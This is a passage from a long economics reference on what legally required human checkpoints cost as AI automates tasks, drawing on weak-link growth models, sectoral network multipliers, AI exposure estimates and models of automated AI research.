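growth = baseline + capital's share of income × (machine improvement − human improvement).

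The baseline covers people getting better at their tasks and any general gains. For private business, it is at most −0.1% a year. Machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. With capital earning 35% of income, the formula gives −0.1 + 0.35 × 3.6, which is roughly the 1.2% a year in the official statistics.

A firm hands a task to a machine when the machine becomes as cheap as the person, so the switch adds nothing to productivity at first. The gain comes later, as the machine keeps improving and the person doesn't. A rule that keeps a person at a checkpoint therefore costs almost nothing in the first year after the machine becomes competitive. But at a gap of 3.6 points a year, the machine could do the same work for half the money after about 19 years, even if wages and the cost of renting machines stayed the same. In the computer industry, where the gap is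 9.5 points, that would take about seven years. An evaluation done soon after a machine becomes competitive will find a small cost, but that estimate will soon be out of date.

Jones and Tonetti then calculate what would have happened if machines had kept improving at their historical rate but had never taken over any task that people still did in 1950. As machines did their existing tasks more cheaply, the economy would have spent less and less of its income on those tasks, and capital's share of income would have fallen almost to zero instead of reaching 42%. At least 87% of productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 would have disappeared. Compounded over the period, productivity would have risen by roughly 12% instead of 140%. Freezing automation in 1987 would have removed about half of later growth in retail and software, 57% in motor vehicles and 20% in computers. In agriculture, freezing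 it in 1950 would have removed 28%.

The 87% figure is uncertain. With an elasticity of 0.1, it falls to 57%. If the true rate of automation was half of what ChatGPT reported, the minimum gap between machine and human improvement drops from 3.6 points to 0.1, and most of the result disappears. In Jones and Tonetti's January 2026 draft, the freeze removed "essentially all" productivity growth, and they called the use of ChatGPT the key "weak link" in their results. A summary of their February talk, Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), put automation's share of past growth at "around half". The 87% comes from the March draft, which carries a warning that the numbers may change.

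The exercise also assumes that researchers would have carried on as before, though Jones and Tonetti concede that their efforts would presumably have shifted. If firms couldn't use machines in new tasks, more inventors would have worked on making people better at those tasks. And the freeze applies to every task that machines took over in 73 years, while a checkpoint applies to one step. The estimate is good evidence that a very broad ban on automation would be ruinous, but it is little help in judging the cost of a few well-chosen checkpoints.

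### Running the model forward

To model the future, Jones and Tonetti add research. Part of each year's output funds research, which produces ideas that improve machines faster than they improve people. More tasks then become worth automating, which raises output and funds more research. They consider three long-run outcomes: machines eventually do everything, people always do 3% of tasks, or the human share shrinks towards zero without reaching it.

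In the first simulation, AI continues the trend of the whole private business sector. Growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. In Jones's May slides, the gain is 15%. The three long-run outcomes look the same on a graph for the next 75 years.

In the second simulation, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and reaches nearly 10% by 2040, or 13% in the May slides. If machines can eventually do every task, growth accelerates so fast that the equations give infinite income around 2060, which is best read as the point where the model stops being useful. If people must always do a few essential tasks, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti, relying on introspection, assume people improve at their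 work.

Machines may be unable to do some tasks for decades, such as helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. A law that reserves tasks for people would have the same effect in the model. In the slow simulation, permanently reserving 3% of tasks costs almost nothing within the lifetime of anyone now voting on it. In the fast simulation, it becomes the main limit on growth by about 2060. Legislators who don't know which future is coming can't know what a permanent rule will cost, but a rule that expires or comes up for review would limit the risk.

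### Bottleneck work and other work

A 3% reservation could also cost little if the economy can grow without more of the reserved work. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) distinguishes *bottleneck work* from *supplementary work*. Work is a bottleneck if, without people or machines doing ever more of it, output would stop growing or the work's value would rise without limit. Work is supplementary if output can keep growing while the amount of that work stays fixed and its price stays within bounds. Restrepo's examples of bottleneck work include producing energy, delivering goods and advancing science, while his examples of supplementary work include hospitality, the arts, customer support and the work of judges.

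Restrepo assumes that computers can eventually do all valuable work at some finite cost, and that computing power grows without limit. Under those assumptions, machines end up doing all bottleneck work, because leaving any of it entirely to a fixed number of people would hold back everything else. Some supplementary work may stay with people for good, since computing power is worth more elsewhere. In a version of the paper quoted by Fortune (2026), Restrepo writes that much of today's work "may never be automated". Requiring a person for such work would cost nothing, because employers would choose one anyway.

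The categories don't fit checkpoints neatly, because the law can turn supplementary work into a bottleneck by making other production wait for it. An economy could grow for a long time with a fixed number of judges, but not if every shipment needed a judge's signature. The effect on growth depends on whether the number of required human decisions rises with output.

Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, considers what happens if computers can never do some of the bottleneck work. Bara is thinking of physical tasks that are too hard for robots, but a legal reservation would work the same way, since no amount of computing power could replace the person. In Bara's version the elasticity between human and computer work is exactly one. If human work has a weight β, output grows at

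(1 − β) × growth of computing power + β × (growth of labour + growth of labour's productivity).

With a weight of 5% and no growth in labour or its productivity, the reserved work would slow growth by only a twentieth, and output could still rise without limit. With an elasticity below one, the same 5% would eventually stop growth. The effect of a small human requirement therefore depends on the elasticity. Most estimates of how easily capital replaces labour are below one, which suggests that growth would stop, but they describe whole industries or economies rather than how well a business can cope with a shortage of one particular kind of approval.

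### Would research remove the bottlenecks?

Several critics think Jones and Tonetti exaggerate how long weak links will last. In Jones and Tonetti's model, one common stock of ideas improves machines at all tasks. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that firms would have intense incentives to aim research at the tasks holding them back. Coey also suggests adding AI workers whose numbers can grow with investment, and AI that speeds up AI research, but admits that suggesting these changes is much easier than building a model that includes them.

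Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a blog post, accepts most of the model but disputes the speed of automation. It predicts that robots will match a typical person at general labour by about 2030, and that the economy will be growing by at least 30% a year by 2040. The case for faster automation of cognitive work is strong. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, so they miss most of the recent progress in AI, including the rapid growth in the length of tasks AI systems can complete. The case for physical work is weaker, because the post mostly extrapolates from cognitive tasks and a few demonstrations of dexterity.

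Speed matters a great deal here. Jones and Tonetti give a rough test for whether growth will run away:

Φ ≈ (0.5% + *x*/(1 − σ)) / 3%,

where *x* is the fraction of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year, 0.5% is the rate at which people improve, and 3% is the economy's initial growth rate. Growth explodes if Φ is above one. The historical rate of 1.7% gives a value just under one, and the computer industry's rate of about 4% gives about two. So even a modest error in the measured rate could put the economy on the other side of the line.

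Other theoretical work suggests that complementary tasks needn't prevent rapid growth. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models machines that improve as they gather data, and finds that automation can spread fast enough to outweigh the Baumol effect. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) cites a model by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

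If the critics are right, however, legal checkpoints become more expensive. Research can remove weak links that exist because machines aren't good enough, but not those that exist because the law requires a person. Bayesian Investor argues that the elasticity stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human, but a legal checkpoint keeps one of them human. Faster progress everywhere else then only brings the economy to the lower rows of the opening table sooner. Research aimed at the bottleneck could still help by letting each person check more cases, for instance with software that gathers the evidence and picks out the doubtful items. Coey raises the related possibility that people and machines will do bottleneck tasks together, which the original model rules out.

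Other slow steps could also make a checkpoint matter less. Bayesian Investor expects energy to be among the main limits after 2030. Aghion and colleagues similarly note that computers have become about 100 billion times faster since the Second World War, while power plants have improved only modestly and thermodynamics limits how much better they can get. Suppose that 5 of the original 100 goes to energy that never gets cheaper, 5 to the human check, and 90 to machine work. When machine work is a hundred times cheaper, the regulated producer's costs are 10.9 and the rival's are 5.95. The regulated producer's costs are then about 1.8 times the rival's instead of six times, and the ratio can never exceed two, however cheap machine work becomes.

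## In which sectors is a human requirement expensive, and in which is it cheap?

A checkpoint costs the economy more when it holds back a larger gain, and when more of the economy depends on the sector it applies to. The following index, which is this reference's own and deliberately simple, combines the two:

aggregate cost ≈ network weight × blocked gain.

The *network weight* is how many points GDP growth rises when a sector's productivity growth rises by one point. Suppose checkpoints cover 5% of a sector's work, and machines improve at that work 3.6 points a year faster than people, which is the gap Jones and Tonetti estimate for US private business. The sector then loses about 0.05 × 3.6 = 0.18 points of annual productivity growth, which is its blocked gain. This lowers annual GDP growth by about 0.07 points if the sector's network weight is 0.4, and by about 0.007 points if it is 0.04.

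Economists have calculated the weights from official data. The blocked gains are much less certain, because studies of AI and productivity don't separate work that the law requires a person to do from work that firms choose to give to people. The index also leaves out the harm that human checks prevent.

### Weights that include machines and buildings

A Domar weight, which is a sector's sales divided by GDP, measures how much a small change in the sector's productivity affects GDP while the stock of capital stays the same. Human requirements can last for decades, which is long enough for investment to respond too. *Aggregate Implications of Changing Sectoral Trends* (Foerster, Hornstein and colleagues, 2022) includes that response, using data from 1950 to 2018 for the US private economy, divided into 16 sectors. Each sector buys materials, which it uses up within a year, and capital goods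 such as machines and buildings, which last longer. A sector's *long-run multiplier* is its effect on GDP growth once both kinds of purchase have adjusted.

A two-sector version shows how this works. One sector makes consumer goods and the other makes machines for both. Capital earns a share α of each sector's income. If the machine makers' productivity growth rises by one point, the stock of machines grows one point faster. The machine makers use machines themselves, so the gain feeds back as it does in Jones's multiplier, and their output grows by 1/(1 − α) points in total. The extra machines also raise growth in consumer goods by α/(1 − α). If the machine makers' share of GDP is *s*, their multiplier is

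*s* + α/(1 − α).

With α at one-third, machine makers that account for 10% of GDP have a multiplier of 0.6, compared with 0.1 for a sector of the same size that sells only to households.

For all 16 sectors, the formula is

**m** = **s** + **ΞΩαs**.

Here **s** lists the sectors' shares of value added, and **α** lists their capital shares. **Ω** records which sectors make capital goods for which others, and **Ξ** is a version of the Leontief inverse that covers capital goods as well as materials. The first term reflects a sector's size, and the second reflects its position in the network.

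Construction and durable goods, which include vehicles, machinery and computers, produce close to 80% of the capital used in almost every sector. Construction therefore has a multiplier of 0.17 despite producing only 5% of value added, and durable goods have one of 0.42 despite producing 13%. Productivity growth in construction fell by almost 5 percentage points between 1950 and 1980, which by itself would have lowered GDP growth by about 0.85 points.

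Professional and business services come second, with a multiplier of 0.25. This sector includes law, consulting, office administration and computer systems design. Apart from computer systems, it makes few capital goods, but it sells a great deal to the firms that do. Roughly a fifth of what industries spend on materials goes to professional and business services, and durable goods makers buy more from them than from any other sector outside their own. Finance, insurance and real estate supply about as much, but much of it goes into housing, which households consume directly, so their multiplier is only 0.14 even though they are slightly larger.

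The earlier comparison of freight and hairdressing held capital fixed, so the total cost did not depend on whether a sector sold to firms or to households. Once capital can grow, the total cost depends on whether the buyers make capital goods. The multiplier already includes these links between sectors, so it replaces the Domar weight. It applies to productivity per unit of value added, so an analyst first has to convert any cost given as a share of sales.

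Business cycles show a similar pattern, according to *The Investment Network, Sectoral Comovement, and the Changing U.S. Business Cycle* (vom Lehn and Winberry, 2022). A few "investment hubs" produce most capital goods, and shocks to those hubs and their main suppliers have large effects on total employment. An earlier version of the paper adds that shocks to other sectors don't have large aggregate effects. These results concern temporary shocks, so they can't be used to estimate the cost of a permanent rule, but they are a separate reason to think that the makers of capital goods matter more than their size suggests.

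The multipliers apply to lasting changes in growth. For a one-time change in a sector's productivity, Foerster and colleagues give a simpler rule, in which the level of GDP eventually changes by the productivity change times the sector's share of value added, divided by labour's average share of income. If labour earns two-thirds of income, every sector's weight, including construction's, is 1.5 times its share. This rule suits a checkpoint that blocks one fixed saving. The multipliers are the better guide when a checkpoint keeps out a machine that improves every year, because that slows growth.

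The latest official table available to Foerster and colleagues on which sectors produce capital goods for which others dates from 1997. It includes software but omits some other intellectual property. As a test, they treated half of the relevant output of professional and business services as investment, which they consider an upper bound. The sector's multiplier rose from 0.25 to 0.36, and those of construction and durable goods fell. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis has since extended the underlying industry accounts to 2024 (BEA 2026), so at least the sector shares can be updated.

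The model also leaves out foreign trade. A country that can import machines can avoid part of the cost of a rule on its own machine makers. In a simple version with trade, Foerster and colleagues found that imported capital goods made a limited but growing difference.

### Where AI would raise productivity most

The projected gains from AI vary across sectors in a different pattern from the weights. *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2026) covers 65 US industries and finds that AI could add up to 0.9 percentage points a year to economy-wide productivity growth over the next decade. The gains are largest in knowledge-intensive services and smallest in manual work.

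A related study of OECD and G20 economies by Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Meets Trade*, sets out the calculation:

sector's gain = gain per task × share of tasks exposed × rise in adoption.

A task counts as *exposed* if AI would let someone do it at least 50% faster. By this test, 45% of tasks in professional services are exposed, 48% in finance and 52% in information technology services. In construction the figure is between 10% and 20%, depending on the country.

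Suppose the gain per task is 30% and a further 40% of firms adopt AI over ten years. Professional services, with 45% of tasks exposed, become 0.30 × 0.45 × 0.40 = 5.4% more productive, or about 0.54 points a year. Multiplying by the sector's weight of 0.25 gives 0.14 points of GDP growth a year. Construction, with 15% of tasks exposed, gains 0.18 points a year, which adds 0.03 points to GDP growth. So a rule that kept AI out of professional services altogether would cost more than four times as much as the same rule in construction, even though construction has a higher weight relative to its size.

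The 30% figure is probably too low by now. The *Supplemental Appendix* to the US paper draws on seven studies of workers using AI, conducted between 2020 and the end of 2023. They covered call-centre staff with an early AI assistant, professionals writing with ChatGPT and programmers using GitHub Copilot, among others. The average gain was 37%, or 31% without the coding studies. Some studies measured time saved and others extra output, but a 40% saving in time means 67% more output per hour. After Filippucci and colleagues converted every result to extra output, the average rose to 57%.

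The tools have also improved a great deal. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026), an essay by a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, reports that by August 2026 researchers at the leading AI companies had largely stopped writing their own code. The exposure ratings are likewise based on the language models of 2023. The order of the sectors is more reliable than the size of the gains, but only while software improves faster than robots, because the ratings in *AI Meets Trade* exclude robots.

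Using these figures to estimate blocked gains has a more basic problem. The seven studies measured the gains from people working with AI, which a human requirement usually doesn't block. A lawyer can still use AI to draft a contract in half the time and then sign it. The requirement blocks only the further saving from doing without the lawyer, which none of the studies measured. High exposure shows where firms may soon want to remove people, but not how much they would save.

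### Ten sectors compared

In the table, the shares and multipliers come from Foerster and colleagues. The ratios between them are approximate because the published multipliers are rounded. The exposure percentages come from Filippucci and colleagues, except for mining. *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2025) gives the mining range of 10–30%, which allows for more capable software. "Judged" marks an estimate made for this table. The two groups of economists draw sector boundaries differently, so their sectors match only loosely. Professional and business services, for example, include waste collection as well as law.

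| Sector | Share of value added (measured) | Long-run multiplier (modelled) | Multiplier ÷ share | Tasks exposed to AI (rated) | Cost of a human requirement (inferred) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Durable goods | 13% | 0.42 | 3.2 | Low (judged) | Moderate now, highest of all with capable robots |
| Professional and business services | 9% | 0.25 | 2.8 | 45% | Highest now |
| Construction | 5% | 0.17 | 3.4 | 10–20% | Low now, high with capable robots |
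| Wholesale trade | 7% | 0.15 | 2.1 | Medium (judged) | Moderate |
| Finance, insurance and real estate, excluding housing | 10% | 0.14 | 1.4 | 48% | High |
| Information | 5% | 0.08 | 1.6 | 43–47% | Moderate |
| Transport and warehousing | 4% | 0.07 | 1.7 | Low (judged) | Low now, moderate with driverless vehicles |
| Education and health | 6% | 0.06 | 1.0 | Medium (judged) | Low for each requirement, high in total |
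| Mining | 2% | 0.05 | 2.4 | 10–30% | Low unless the rule limits output |
| Arts, entertainment and food service | 4% | 0.04 | 1.1 | Low (judged) | Low |

The ratio of multiplier to share is useful for comparing rules that affect the same amount of work. A rule that slows productivity growth in a given amount of construction work reduces GDP growth about three times as much as a rule that does the same in restaurants and theatres.

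Professional and business services rank first today because they combine a large weight with high exposure. This sector includes rules that require a lawyer, auditor or engineer to sign something, and some of the cost of those rules ends up in the price of machines and buildings. But durable goods could catch up. Weight times exposure is 0.25 × 45% for professional services, and durable goods would match that once AI could help with 27% of their tasks. With the higher multiplier of 0.36 for professional services, the threshold would be at least 39%. Construction, with its smaller weight, would need to reach 66%.

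*Miracle or Myth* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2024) finds larger gains to the whole economy when robotics extends them from office work to manual work. A permanent rule that keeps people on factory lines or building sites may therefore look cheap when legislators pass it and later become one of the most expensive in the economy.

### Why health care can be both cheap and costly

Health care and education are mainly used by individuals, and few firms buy them as inputs. The multiplier for the two sectors together is no larger than their share of value added, because their effect through other sectors rounds to zero. For the same amount of work, slower productivity growth in a hospital costs the economy less than a third as much as it does on a building site.

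Hospitals, however, have many more human requirements than construction sites. Suppose the law reserves half of all work in education and health for people, but only 5% in construction, and machines improve 3.6 points a year faster than people in both sectors. These percentages are invented. Education and health lose 1.8 points of productivity growth a year, which costs the economy 1.8 × 0.06 = 0.11 points of GDP growth. Construction loses 0.18 points of productivity growth, which costs 0.03 points of GDP growth. Together, the rules in education and health cost more than three times as much as those in construction, although any one of them costs less than a similar rule in construction.

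The weight of 0.06 is probably out of date as well, since it is based on the sector's average share from 1950 to 2018. Over that period, labour in education and health grew by 3.3% a year, compared with 1.6% in the whole private economy, while the sector's measured productivity fell slightly. Some of that fall may be a measurement problem, but a sector that adds workers faster than the rest of the economy will tend to have a higher weight today than its long-run average.

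Further automation elsewhere could raise the weight again. The multipliers leave out the Baumol effect because they come from a model with elasticities of one, where spending shares stay constant however much prices change. Filippucci and colleagues find that the effect on US growth stays small if consumers readily switch to whatever becomes cheaper, or if workers and capital can move freely between sectors.

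The *Supplemental Appendix* explains why movement matters. Suppose two sectors start with equal sales and equal productivity, and one becomes *R* times as productive as the other. Spending on the faster sector, relative to the slower one, changes by a factor of

*R*^(σ−1) if workers can move, and *R*^((σ−1)/σ) if they can't,

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between the two sectors' products. With an elasticity of 0.5 and a tenfold difference in productivity, the slower sector ends up with 76% of spending if workers can move and 91% if they can't. In the second case, the slower sector never gets the extra workers that would have raised its output and held down its prices.

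Health care may well meet neither condition. A patient who needs an operation can't substitute cheap software for it, and licensing keeps out most workers who lose jobs elsewhere. The sector's weight in the economy will rise faster under a rule that also limits who can do the work than under one that only requires a person.

Production networks also leave out health care's role in keeping people in every industry well enough to work. A rule that delays treatment can therefore cost other industries more than the table shows, and one that prevents medical errors can save them more.

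### Could heavy industry grow without everyone else?

All these weights hold only if the economy still resembles today's. Binder argues that AI could change it so much that human-dependent services no longer limit industrial growth. AI that can do all human intellectual work could also control robots, he reasons, and factories can make both robots and computer chips. Mines, power stations, metalworks, machine makers, chip plants and builders could then supply one another with everything they need, including robot workers. This industrial core would grow equally fast whether or not AI could replace doctors, lawyers or babysitters.

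He estimates the speed with a method that the mathematician John von Neumann devised, which finds the fastest rate at which an economy can reproduce itself. In the simplest case, a single industry makes everything it uses. Let *a* be the materials it needs per unit of output, *k* the capital it needs per unit of yearly output, and δ the fraction of capital that wears out each year. If it reinvests everything, it grows at

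*g* = (1 − *a*)/*k* − δ.

With invented values of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.05, growth is 0.78 a year, and output doubles in under eleven months. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, the first part of Binder's technical series, runs the same calculation for about 400 US industries at once to find the mix that grows fastest. That mix is heavily weighted towards machinery and metals. If factories run at the rate they could manage in an emergency, the central estimate of growth is 0.788 a year.

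Robots add little to the cost. A $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of people paid $30 an hour pays for itself in six weeks. If half of output went to people instead of new factories, the economy would still double every 20 months. Reaching that growth rate would take longer, because today's economy makes few robots and a lot of consumer goods. Binder expects the first doubling of electricity output to take about four years.

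These figures describe physical output, and Binder doesn't convert them into GDP, so it would be wrong to compare a yearly doubling with the growth rates in the table. They also depend on AI that can do everything people can. A commenter on Moorhouse (2026), a podcast interview with Binder, fairly observes that Binder shows that such growth is possible but says very little about how likely it is.

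The main counter-argument is that industries are too interconnected for a core to break away. Almost every industry uses steel, concrete, copper or something made from them, so a core that had to make all its own supplies might need nearly as many industries as a large country has. Foerster and colleagues offer some support for this with US data, finding that every sector supplies materials to all the others to some degree and that durable goods makers depend heavily on professional services. If the law requires a person to audit a machine maker's accounts or approve its designs, part of the supposedly independent core still depends on people.

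This objection is weaker than it looks, because purchases recorded in an economy full of human workers overstate what a core of robots would need. Much of what factories buy today, such as office space and payroll services, is needed because people work there. Binder's AI could also do most of the remaining office work. But automation wouldn't remove legal requirements, and even a small one could matter a great deal.

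The dispute over chips shows why small steps in production are hard to assess. In the comments on *The AI Industrial Explosion*, one reader suggests that chip-making could be the main bottleneck because it is complex and has long lead times. Binder replies that chips are a small part of the capital required, and that building more plants could make up for the delays. He concedes that he hasn't studied the question in detail and that a bottleneck might be hidden inside a larger sector. Legal checkpoints are hard to assess for the same reason. An inspection that only a few hundred people are qualified to do would barely show up in national accounts, but it could stop every plant that needs it.

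Binder is not very worried about such remnants. If people must still do one task in 20, he argues, production can grow 20-fold before it runs short of workers, because everyone freed from the other 19 tasks can help with the last one. By then, he expects, engineers will probably have automated that task too. But licensing can stop people from moving to the last task, and engineers can't automate a task the law reserves for people.

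### How a core would change the ranking

The effect of a checkpoint in a self-supplying core depends heavily on whether it raises costs, limits output or causes delay. Higher costs slow growth surprisingly little. Mining is about 1% of the core's output, and *The AI Industrial Explosion* finds that doubling or tripling the capital needed to mine several important metals would lower the growth rate by only about 0.02, from 0.788. Even if robots and computing cost ten times as much, the economy would still double in just over two years at today's rates of factory use.

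A limit on output is far more serious than a tenfold rise in supervisors' pay, which would be a minor nuisance. Suppose each million tonnes of ore needs one licensed supervisor, and the number of supervisors can't grow. Once every supervisor is busy, the core has to find ways to use less ore or stop growing.

Delay becomes expensive when idle capital could be reproducing itself. If a finished factory stands idle for three months waiting for an inspector, the delay costs about 1.3% of the factory's value at an interest rate of 5%. In an economy that grows at a continuous rate of 0.8 a year, the same wait costs about 22%, since e^(0.8 × 0.25) ≈ 1.22. An hour-long inspection could therefore be one of the most expensive checkpoints in the economy if the queue for it is long.

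The next table gives the resulting judgements. All of them are inferences.

| Where the law requires a person | If industries remain interdependent | If a core can supply itself |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals and schools | Cheap for each requirement, costly in total | Little effect on the core's growth, though people still pay more for care and teaching |
| Law, auditing and design | Expensive, because makers of capital goods buy these services | Expensive only where the core still has to use them |
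| Approval of new buildings | Cheap now, expensive as building work becomes automated | Very expensive if it causes delay |
| Machine and chip making | Most expensive once robots are capable | Very expensive if staffing must rise with output |
| Mining and power | Fairly cheap | Cheap if the rule only raises costs, very expensive if it limits output |

On both views, requirements on machine makers and builders become expensive once robots can do the work. The views differ most on mining and power. Foerster and colleagues give these sectors multipliers of only 0.05 and 0.03, but no core could expand for long without more metal and electricity. Binder notes that the United States now consumes about four-fifths of what it produces, and that most of its investment replaces worn-out capital. While that remains true, the weights from today's economy are the better guide.

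## Is AI research the most expensive place to require a human?

Sector rankings rarely list research separately, because firms in nearly every industry do it. It is also small. Benjamin Jones's *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025) puts it at about 3% of the economy, and AI research is only part of that. (The weak-link models are by Charles Jones.) With a Domar weight of 0.03, a 10% drop in the effectiveness of research would reduce GDP by 0.3%.

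That estimate leaves out most of what research does. A better way to make steel raises productivity for as long as mills use it, and better statistical software also speeds up the next round of research. Many users pay nothing for the idea, so research budgets understate its value. Growth economists often write

growth of *A* = *E* × *A*^(−β),

where *A* is the level of technology, *E* is research effort, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find as technology advances. In these *semi-endogenous* growth models, steady growth requires ever more effort. If effort is always 10% lower than it would have been, technology eventually ends up about 10%/β lower. With an invented β of 2, that is a 5% loss, about 17 times the Domar estimate.

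AI research has a further peculiarity. Better AI can do more of the research itself, so *E* rises with *A*.

### Two feedback loops

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, study this possibility with an *innovation network*, which is like a production network but for ideas. Progress in one sector makes research in others more productive, as when faster chips let software researchers run more experiments.

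Automating research strengthens two feedback loops. In the technological loop, better technology makes research more productive, which improves technology again. In the economic loop, higher output pays for more research. Diminishing returns to ideas work against both. Davidson and colleagues show that if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns, growth becomes *explosive*, meaning the growth rate keeps rising.

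A simplified version, which is not the paper's own, makes the condition concrete. Suppose machines do a share *f* of the tasks in software research, a fixed number of people do the rest, and the elasticity of substitution between them is one. When AI software improves by 1%, research effort rises by *f*%. If the improvement also earns enough to buy η% more computing power, effort rises by *f*(1 + η)% in total. Growth speeds up when

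*f*(1 + η) > β.

Sectors that couldn't sustain accelerating growth alone may do so together. Suppose a 1% gain in software eventually brings a further 0.7% in software and 0.5% in chips, and a 1% gain in chips brings a further 0.4% in chips and 0.6% in software. Each sector's effect on itself is below one, so gains in either sector alone would fade. But the product of the two cross-effects, 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30, is greater than (1 − 0.7) × (1 − 0.4) = 0.18, so growth explodes. The mathematics resembles the Leontief inverse, except that the rounds of gains grow here, whereas the rounds of purchases in the Leontief inverse have a finite total only because they eventually shrink.

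If a law halved the share of software research that machines could do, both effects on software would halve. The comparison would then be 0.15 against 0.39, and growth would no longer explode in either software or chips, even though the law would apply to only a few thousand programmers.

Davidson and colleagues also run a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress. When machines do all software research and only 5% of the work in other sectors, the model reaches a singularity, the point where its equations give infinite output, within six years. People still do 95% of the work outside software in this scenario, so rules protecting those jobs wouldn't prevent the singularity, but a rule requiring humans in software research might.

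Nobody yet knows whether software progress could keep accelerating without help from the rest of the network. The research organisation Forethought puts the odds at about 50% that the software loop is enough by itself, 65% for the loop that runs through better chip technology, and 80% for the one that runs through making more chips. These are careful guesses, and with odds this uncertain, requiring a human in software research could block an enormous gain or one that would have slowed to a stop anyway.

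### What an approval step would do

A law might require people to do part of the research, such as choosing the experiments and approving each change to the training code. A simple example of the effect includes only the software loop, and assumes that β is 0.8 and that software initially improves at a continuous rate of 100% a year. All the values are illustrative.

| Research tasks reserved for people | Growth rate after four years | Total improvement after four years | When the equations give infinity |
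|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500% a year | 3,100-fold | Year 5 |
| 5% | 250% a year | 450-fold | After 6.7 years |
| 10% | 167% a year | 165-fold | Year 10 |
| 20% | 100% a year | 55-fold | Never |
| 25% | 83% a year | 38-fold | Never |

Reserving 5% of the tasks for humans eliminates six-sevenths of the improvement by year four, and reserving 20% ends the explosion. These figures probably understate the effect, because they assume an elasticity of substitution of one between tasks. If the tasks are complements, even the 5% reservation would eventually stop the acceleration.

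A fixed delay has a different effect. Suppose an AI system takes 160 days to develop its successor, and each later generation takes half as long as the one before. The first six generations would take 315 days, and all later generations combined would take only five more. A compulsory 14-day wait after each generation would lengthen the first six to 399 days, and a 90-day wait would lengthen them to 855.

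The 14-day wait adds 9% to the time for the first generation but almost quadruples the time for the sixth, from 5 days to 19. It also rules out a singularity, since there can never be more than 26 generations a year. A fixed wait therefore has little effect while progress is slow but limits its speed when it is fast, which is roughly what a cautious legislator would want. It also needs few people, because a team that reviews one model per generation does the same amount of work however much research the machines have done. A rule requiring approval of every experiment needs more reviewers as experiments multiply.

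The example overstates the delay if researchers can carry on with the previous model while they wait.

### Bottlenecks that no law created

Benjamin Jones doubts that brilliant machines would speed up most fields so dramatically. In his model, research consists of complementary tasks. He draws on his earlier study with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which covered hundreds of scientific and technological fields and found a median estimate corresponding to an elasticity of 0.5. That study compared people on research teams, not machines, so it is only indirect evidence about AI.

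Suppose that machines, buildings and materials take a third of research spending at the start. Even infinitely productive machines can then multiply the rate of progress by at most

(1 / (⅔ × ρ))²,

where ρ is the share of today's human research tasks that people still do. If people keep all of them, the limit is 2.25. If machines take over a quarter, it is 4, and if they take over 90%, it is 225. A tenfold acceleration, which Jones uses as his definition of "transformative" AI, requires machines to take over about half. His main conclusion is that the range of tasks machines can do matters more than how good they are at them.

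On this calculation, a law that reserved a tenth of human research tasks for people would still allow progress to go 225 times faster, provided that everyone who loses their old tasks can move to the reserved tenth and laboratories can spend their savings on hiring still more people. Jones assumes in his examples that machines do half of all research tasks at the start. If a licence or security clearance kept the number of people on each reserved task from rising, the limit under the same equations would be 15 times.

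Equipment limits progress as well. If AI can take over only half of what non-labour inputs do, while microscopes, particle accelerators, buildings and electricity do the other half, and people keep all their current tasks, infinite intelligence speeds up progress by just 44%. In such fields, human approval adds relatively little delay, since an experiment on cells might take six weeks and its approval an afternoon.

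Jones expects far more acceleration in fields such as pure mathematics and software design, where nearly all the work is cognitive, than in drug development. AI research is mostly software, but testing an idea can require a long training run on scarce computers. It is therefore likely to accelerate more than most sciences, but less than in the extreme case that Davidson and colleagues simulate.

Extra researchers help only if they can divide a problem into useful parts, work on them at the same time and combine the results, according to a post from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. Standard growth models assume that researchers can do this without limit. The post's author still thinks automated research will probably produce a technological explosion, but perhaps a later one. If research steps have to follow one another, a compulsory wait is also harder to offset, because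 a laboratory can't recover the lost days by running more AI agents.

New ideas then have to reach the rest of the economy. Jones calls this the "double bottleneck" because the slowest tasks hold back each field and the slowest fields hold back overall growth. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* similarly argues that ideas will still face barriers to implementation, no matter how many non-human scientists produce them.

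These objections make a singularity less likely, but a human checkpoint in research would still be expensive. Jones calculates that if AI raised productivity growth from 1.8% to 2.6% a year, people in 150 years would have about 50 times today's standard of living, instead of about 15 times. A rule that blocked even this modest increase in growth would eventually cost more than most of the rules in hospitals, railways and law firms put together.

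### What laboratories do now

For now, the companies need people anyway. In November, OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) that its agents complete 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The rate varies widely with the kind of work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but fail at 75% of complex coding tasks for *inference* (running finished models).

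The 46% is a success rate on tasks researchers chose to delegate, so it doesn't mean machines do 46% of AI research. If successes were independent, an agent would finish three such tasks in a row about 10% of the time. A law requiring a researcher to check the results would cost OpenAI little today. But the rate doubled in seven months, so any estimate of that cost will soon be out of date.

OpenAI also reserves some decisions for people, who set research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system, according to its September report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026). This is the company's own practice, which it can change.

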